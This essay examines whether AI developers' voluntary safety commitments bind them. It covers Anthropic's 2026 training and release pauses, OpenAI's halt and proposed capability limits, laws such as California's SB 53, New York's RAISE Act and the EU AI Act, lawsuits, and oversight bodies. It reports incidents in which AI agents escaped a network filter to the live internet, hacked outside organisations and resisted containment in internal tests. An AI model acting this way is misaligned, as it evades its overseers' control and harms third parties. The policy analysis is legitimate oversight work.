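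Those customers were reacting to a military contract, not to a weaker safety framework. On 24 February, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause, and Claude reached first place four days later. The withdrawal evidently didn't deter many new customers that week, although few of them may have heard about it.

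## Does a pause by choice replace a rule that requires one?

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new models. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had gone public in a share sale that raised $81 billion, according to AP. OpenAI had halted much of its training in September, and hours after Amodei's announcement it proposed limits for the whole industry. If companies will pause without being required to, losing a written rule may matter less than critics fear.

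### What Anthropic announced

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons that September for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, but not to halt training. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, whatever its rivals did.

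By November Anthropic was doing more on its own. It postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict vast amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted the six weeks mainly to improve both. No incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, most of them from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

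The condition for ending the pause on releases is less precise. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the pause was meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. That is a sensible aim, but people could disagree for years about whether Anthropic had achieved it. The models already on sale stayed available during the pause.

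Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

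The wait slows research only a little if the new model is only slightly better, because researchers can keep working with the old one. Suppose the new model would let them do 20% more work each day. By waiting 14 days, they lose 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If the model would double their output, they lose 14 days. The wait therefore slows Anthropic most when AI is speeding up AI research most, which is when Amodei thinks a delay matters.

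### OpenAI's halt and its proposal

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models because of an accident. On 20 September, an agent training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run. On 25 September it announced that it had also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, though ChatGPT and its developer services continued as normal.

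In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI promised to continue this pause until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its statement to the press was vaguer, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

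Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that developers agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, and loosen that limit as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

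They also suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The score is hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text, but companies use different texts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between developers and misses some of what models gain by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

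In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. He is right about the current text, since no model that anyone might train next year would clearly violate it. But a duty to prove that safeguards work before going further would be a strong limit if developers agreed on a numerical threshold and on who decides whether it has been met.

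### The case for discretion

OpenAI's September pause is the best argument for letting a company's managers decide when to pause. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, but the failure in September was a hole in a network filter. People who write rules in advance can't list every such hole. Even without a rule about network filters, OpenAI's managers saw that the company's safety argument had relied on a false assumption, and they stopped work on all the models that might be affected.

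A company that can resume when it likes may also be more willing to pause. Managers will find it easier to admit that security isn't good enough if the pause is likely to last six weeks rather than a year. This fits Karnofsky's argument about the incentives that Anthropic's old thresholds created.

Six weeks is still a serious sacrifice if the companies are as close as Amodei believes. He wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The staff transfers may be a greater sacrifice, because a team that has lost its senior people can't catch up simply by starting its next training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post cited these transfers as a reason to take the announcement seriously.

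In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. The withdrawn rule might then have required a delay similar to this one. Anthropic delayed training partly to better protect its model weights, which the old policy would probably have required too. But Anthropic can now resume training when it is satisfied with its own progress, whereas the old rule named a security standard that the company had to meet first.

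### What a company can change its mind about

Anthropic changed its position on pausing several times in 2026. In June, two of its executives called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In mid-August, while OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September, it had paused some training after trouble in a cybersecurity test connected with the UK AI Security Institute (Fortune, 2026). Each position may have been reasonable given what Anthropic knew at the time. But it went from saying no pause was required to pausing within three weeks, and it could reverse that decision just as quickly without breaking a promise.

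The reasons for a pause can also disappear. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That sounds sincere, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion also run a company that depends on building AI. A successor to Amodei could weigh the same evidence differently.

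A voluntary pause may also depend on competition. The commenter who praised the staff transfers guessed that Anthropic could accept the delay because Chinese developers were falling behind and OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost almost no ground to its closest rival in those six weeks. The delay would then be the kind of conditional restraint that works in the two-company game, and that restraint might end as soon as either company sped up. OpenAI's main argument for shared rules was the same worry about competition, and it described its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost".

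Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption. Still, the rise suggests that restraint can do less financial harm than companies fear, which weakens the argument that they can't afford to promise it.

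Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees don't trust their employers' discretion. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

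OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told the reporter that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and said it had delayed pretraining a model to improve security. Amodei's essay supported this six days later. Neither reply gave worried employees a rule they could hold their managers to. The article can't show how common these fears are, because its sources are anonymous and alarmed people are more likely to call a reporter.

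### Four tests, five measures

A past pause can be sincere and require real sacrifice without being a binding commitment, because a commitment must also govern what the company does next.

| Measure | Stated duty | Trigger | Cost | Who can insist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Wait until at least January | A single decision about one model | Six weeks, if training was otherwise ready to start | Only Anthropic |
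| Anthropic's release pause | No general release of new advanced models | Whatever Anthropic counts as advanced | Lost sales | Only Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Keep a new model out of capabilities research | Each model that "advances the frontier" | Small, unless the model greatly speeds up research | Only Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stop work on its top models until it has fixed and tested the gap | An escape that had already happened | Lost training time | Only OpenAI |
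| OpenAI's proposed rules | Prove safeguards before passing a threshold | No first threshold yet | None yet | Nobody yet |

The 14-day wait comes closest to a rule, though it is the least burdensome of Anthropic's measures because it applies to models the company hasn't built yet. All the measures fail the last test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its steps over time, so he seems to accept that they are not yet commitments of the kind the company gave up. He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, which is close to the rule Anthropic withdrew for itself.

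### What outsiders could check

The release pause is the easiest to verify, since customers would notice a new model, but it also covers the least. A company can still use the model itself or give it to selected partners. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system, which it called Model 2, for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a pause on releases would not affect that use. As Anthropic told Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

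Outsiders cannot see whether a company has started pretraining. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. A third replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could find out sooner by comparing Anthropic's earlier training schedule with its records of computing use, if Anthropic let them publish the answer. To make the delay a rule, Anthropic would have to name the security standard it is working towards and promise not to start pretraining until the evaluators confirmed that it had met the standard. If it starts in January without doing so, outsiders will not know whether the delay was long enough.

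For the 14-day wait, an evaluator needs two dates, the day training ended and the day someone first used the model for capabilities research. Anthropic would also have to settle what counts as such research, because writing training code and generating training data are both ways of improving the next model. An invented version might read:

> If a new model beats all our earlier models on the agreed research test, our staff will not use it to write training code, generate training data or plan experiments for later models until 14 days after its training ends. An outside evaluator will check our usage records and publish any breach. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust may shorten the wait.

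OpenAI could turn its September pause into a rule by adding one sentence to the Preparedness Framework. The sentence would require OpenAI to stop comparable training whenever a model escapes onto the live internet, which it has already done once voluntarily, and to resume only after an outside tester has failed to repeat the escape. Its plan for shared limits needs more work, but OpenAI could start before its rivals agree. It could publish the perplexity score at which it would pause its next model to test whether people can still monitor it, choose an outside judge, and say which competitor actions would release it from the promise.

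## Can the law hold a company to its own safety policy?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. The state can now sue a company for breaking its framework, whereas compliance used to depend on the company's conscience and reputation. But each company still decides what to promise and can change its framework later.

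### What SB 53 requires

The law places its main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escaping human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

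The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company must explain how it approaches outside assessment, for example, but its explanation could be that it hires assessors when it thinks they would be useful.

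The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of any part outsiders played in them, when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

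Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a company skips three tests that its framework requires, a court might find one violation or three. Even the maximum penalty for three, $3 million, is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law treats as large. A fine of that size won't make a company keep a promise that costs it hundreds of millions of dollars.

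The whistleblower rules may do more, because outsiders rarely see when a company skips a test or interprets a threshold in its own favor. The rules protect employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, the developer may not punish them for reporting it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with directors every quarter. The rules don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

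### Breaking a policy and rewriting it

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have published the same rule. Neither will release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that the model's safeguards stop it from helping with chemical weapons. On 1 June each company has a model ready to sell, but the laboratory needs another two months.

Alder releases its model on 1 June without changing its policy. This violates its own framework, so the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If Alder also publishes a report claiming that it followed the policy, it may have made an illegal false statement. A member of its safety team could report both violations with legal protection.

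On 31 May Birch replaces "until an outside laboratory confirms" with "after considering any available outside advice". It releases its model the next day, and on 30 June it publishes the new policy with a paragraph arguing that faster releases help defenders. Birch appears to have obeyed the law, which gives a company 30 days after a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification that nobody has to approve. The public faces the same danger from Birch's model as from Alder's, and for a month it can't know that Birch has dropped the rule.

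Birch still faces some legal risk. During June its website shows a rule it no longer follows, and a prosecutor could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, not with a private edit. Birch would reply that the law gives it 30 days. If Birch assured a customer in June that it still followed the published rule, it could be liable for a misleading statement. The law also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so the two sides could dispute which edits count.

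SB 53 therefore works best against silent changes. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said that under the law companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That is a real improvement, because Zhu found that companies often left weakenings out of their summaries or described them vaguely. But companies can still abandon commitments openly. To stop Birch, California would have to make it publish a change before relying on that change, or apply the old rule to any model already finished.

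### New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar design. Starting only on 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March. They cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

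New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could, for instance, define what a proper justification for a change must contain, though it is not known whether it will.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, still has to meet the Act's duties by other means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write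 to satisfy the Code's chapter on severe risks.

The Code's signatories agree to assess four dangers: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set criteria for how much risk is acceptable and promise not to proceed with a model that fails them. They also give their frameworks and any updates to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. A year later, it covered manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, probably because of the Code.

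| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Does it set a minimum? | Subjects to cover, but no limit on risk | Much the same, though the regulator can add rules | Named dangers and a duty not to proceed if risk is unacceptable, by criteria the company proposes |
| Who reviews changes? | Nobody beforehand; the company publishes its reasons within 30 days | The Department of Financial Services oversees the law | The AI Office receives updates and can challenge them |
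| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. If a company thought a European fine was likely, the fine could therefore influence its decision to delay a model. The AI Office has so far been cautious. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, but legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

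### One document for ambition, another for the law

In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its new legal duties. It kept its RSP as a separate voluntary policy, where it can describe what it thinks developers should do even if the law doesn't require it. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework.

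A voluntary policy is worth having alongside an enforceable document because it can include goals the company might miss. Suppose a company wants to protect its model weights from foreign spies by next June but thinks it has only an even chance of succeeding. In a voluntary policy, it can announce the goal and report honestly if it fails. If missing the goal could lead to prosecution, its lawyers would advise it to promise less, so a single enforceable document might contain only what the company was already sure of doing.

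The drawback is that the public may watch the wrong document. People argued for months about the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its RSP in February 2026. But the duties to comply and to justify changes apply to the framework the law requires. If that is only the Compliance Framework, Anthropic could rewrite the RSP as often as it liked without triggering those duties. A company could also weaken a promise without changing its wording, by moving it from the enforceable document to the voluntary one.

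Two parts of SB 53 narrow this gap. The law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, and the RSP arguably fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. No court appears to have considered this argument. The law's ban on misleading statements applies more clearly, because it covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following the RSP, it could break the law even if the RSP were unenforceable.

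### The first accusations under SB 53

The first prominent allegation came five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the model's High rating for cybersecurity seemed to require. OpenAI said the wording of its safety policy was ambiguous and defended a narrower reading. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

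Before 2026, that dispute would have ended with each side repeating its interpretation. Now a judge could settle it, but only if the attorney general sues, since a watchdog can't. The law's good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its failure to follow its framework, so OpenAI would have to persuade the judge that its reading was correct, or at least that the text allowed it. No penalty or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed.

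In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, about the Astra releases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. Such an allegation should be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The remaining argument is about how much detail a summary needs, and SB 53 lets a developer put the summary in a longer document such as a system card.

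The most serious incident of the year, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked the state in August to extend the law to models in training and testing, although it hadn't supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it. The legislative session had only days left when OpenAI made the request.

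### When a broken promise is deception

An older law, California's Unfair Competition Law, may be more dangerous to a company that breaks its commitments. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to deceive.

"We monitor every test of our most dangerous models" is a claim about what a company does now, so one unmonitored test makes it false. "We will spend a fifth of our computing power on safety" is a promise. It is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, but a company that meant it and later changed its mind didn't lie. A company that keeps using the promise to attract customers after deciding to drop it is deceiving them. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague for a court to test.

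A policy that openly allows for revision is harder to challenge, although a footnote won't always protect a company whose headline gives the opposite impression. Regulators have also restrained companies that rewrote a promise after people had relied on it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the educational company Gateway Learning of an unfair practice because it had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. This precedent is hard to apply to safety promises. A customer whose data a company has sold can point to a personal loss, but a pause commitment is meant to protect everyone, and few people could show that they bought a chatbot subscription because of it.

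California is now testing the theory against OpenAI. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed protections during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents during testing, but told his office of more than 80.

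Most of these claims concern what OpenAI was doing at the time, so they are stronger than an accusation that it changed a policy. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

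Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person deceived, and 100,000 violations would cost each defendant $250 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. The title page of his complaint cites the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. However, a practice that another law forbids can also count as unfair competition.

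A court order could matter more than the money. Bonta has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, and OpenAI couldn't change such an order on its own. The conditions that state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring have a similar advantage over policies the company can rewrite itself.

### Suing over the danger itself

Four days before Bonta, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law. They want a judge to freeze work on the most advanced models. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) focuses more on AI's dangers than on broken promises. It quotes the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really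 badly".

The nonprofits list five practices that they consider unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- building AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

The last two describe things that have happened and resemble parts of Bonta's case. The first two would require a judge to stop most of the industry's research under a statute that doesn't mention AI, which seems unlikely without a new law. Private plaintiffs under this statute must also show that they lost money or property. The court had made no reported ruling by 13 November.

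If this suit succeeds, it might also discourage executives from sharing their worries. Amodei's estimate is useful to the public because he had no obligation to give it. A claim based on deception creates better incentives, because a company can avoid it by telling the truth.

Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive practices law, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. So when OpenAI later said it had paused training of its most capable models, it was also addressing an issue before a court. In October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another lawsuit, which CBS News covered, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. If that claim succeeds, companies may find it risky to coordinate even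 the restraint they have promised.

### Could Washington cancel these duties?

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted SB 53 without replacing it, companies could keep their safety frameworks on their websites, but California could no longer penalise them for ignoring those frameworks.

In November 2025 Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who opposed an attempt to put such an override into the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The next month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his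 objection to "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that the law is invalid.

Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. A developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty definitions of a safety incident would waste its safety staff's time. But the national rule should be at least as strong as the state rules it replaces. SB 53 already takes this approach to incident reporting by allowing California to let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead if that standard is equivalent or stricter.

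In a policy paper, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a federal system at least as strong as the strictest measures the paper proposes against catastrophic risk. Even then, the paper says, the override should cover only specific functions, such as testing dangerous models, and people should still be able to bring claims under state law. Under those terms, a federal testing regime could replace parts of SB 53 while a deception suit like Bonta's went ahead. Amodei later proposed that the law block training or deployment beyond certain thresholds unless safety has improved enough. This would go beyond SB 53 by setting a minimum standard that a company couldn't change.

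OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, said this looked "kinda like normal federalism". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also wants a national law with mandatory standards and a way to pause development, and hopes for one early in 2027. Miles Brundage, a former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, noted in August that less than a year earlier some of the companies asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. The Next Web, which reported these reactions, described Congress as deadlocked.

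The federal government can also weaken SB 53 without passing a law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon insisted on a contract that required a company to remove a safeguard in its framework, and the company agreed, California might be unable to hold the company to its own policy.

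## Which design features make a commitment last?

Congress may still override SB 53, and even while the law is in force, a company can rewrite its own framework. How long a commitment lasts therefore depends a good deal on how the company designs it. Developers have tried several features that should make a commitment harder to drop, though no single commitment has had all of them.

### Someone other than management controls the amendments

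A manager who stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by keeping a rule is badly placed to judge whether it is out of date. One remedy is to leave that judgement to someone with no stake in the outcome.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has some of the features that make a commitment last. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and an arrangement designed to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. Only the trust holds Class T shares, a special class that lets it elect directors. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this power would grow until the trust could elect a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors.

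When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it kept the trust and gave new shareholders almost no control. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the trust elects most of the directors, and a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own holding company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. This structure protects Anthropic's commitments from investors who want faster releases, but not from the founders.

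The filing sets no end date for the trust's power, but it allows for amendment. Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of the older charter, puts the general shareholder threshold at 85% from November 2024, with a 75% threshold for the founders' voting shares. The share sale may have replaced those thresholds. If an 85% rule still applied and the founders' special share counted towards it, the founders could block any change to the trust but would need another 34.9 percentage points to make one.

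The trust has much less power over the wording of the RSP, which the board can change after consulting the trustees. The review and briefing rights the trust gained in version 3.2 help the trustees find out what the company is doing. But a trustee who dislikes a change to the policy still has to persuade the board or help elect a different one, and electing a new board is a drastic response to a small change.

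OpenAI gave outsiders a different kind of hold over it in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the restructuring in court. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. In return, they obtained these main conditions:

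- the Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them at any time;
- on safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits;
- the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it;
- the committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but may attend its board meetings and see the same information;
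- within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the corporation's board;
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI can't delete these conditions the way Google deleted its list of prohibited applications, because it agreed to them with officials who can sue. But by the four tests of a binding commitment, the conditions fall short: the committee can stop a release, but they state no duty to do so and no trigger. The two boards also shared most of their members at the start, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The public doesn't know whether the committee considered using this power in the case of Astra.

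### The company announces changes in advance

SB 53 lets a company publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. Advance notice would give staff, customers and regulators time to object while the old rule still applied. The condition on OpenAI requires advance notice, but only of governance changes, so raising a threshold in the Preparedness Framework probably wouldn't require notice.

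Anthropic publishes changes to its RSP when they take effect, not beforehand. In its public log, the entry for each new version from October 2024 to May 2026 is dated the day that version took effect. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, people could read the redline but couldn't argue about the change before it took effect.

Sixty days would be a reasonable notice period before a company changes a commitment, since Google's staff took about two months to make the company give up Project Maven. But notice only gives objectors time, and a company that no longer fears losing them, as Google apparently didn't when it signed its classified contract in 2026, can wait out the 60 days and make the change anyway. Attackers might also learn where to look from early notice of a security change, so a company would sometimes have to give the details to a regulator rather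 than publish them.

### Outsiders can look inside and publish

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it had done the work under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have (Mercer, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides whether a piece of information falls into one of them.

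That power mattered in the first major assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and it questioned the company's judgement that its July models had not crossed the threshold for automated research.

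Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, which is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic seems to recognise the difficulty, since it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

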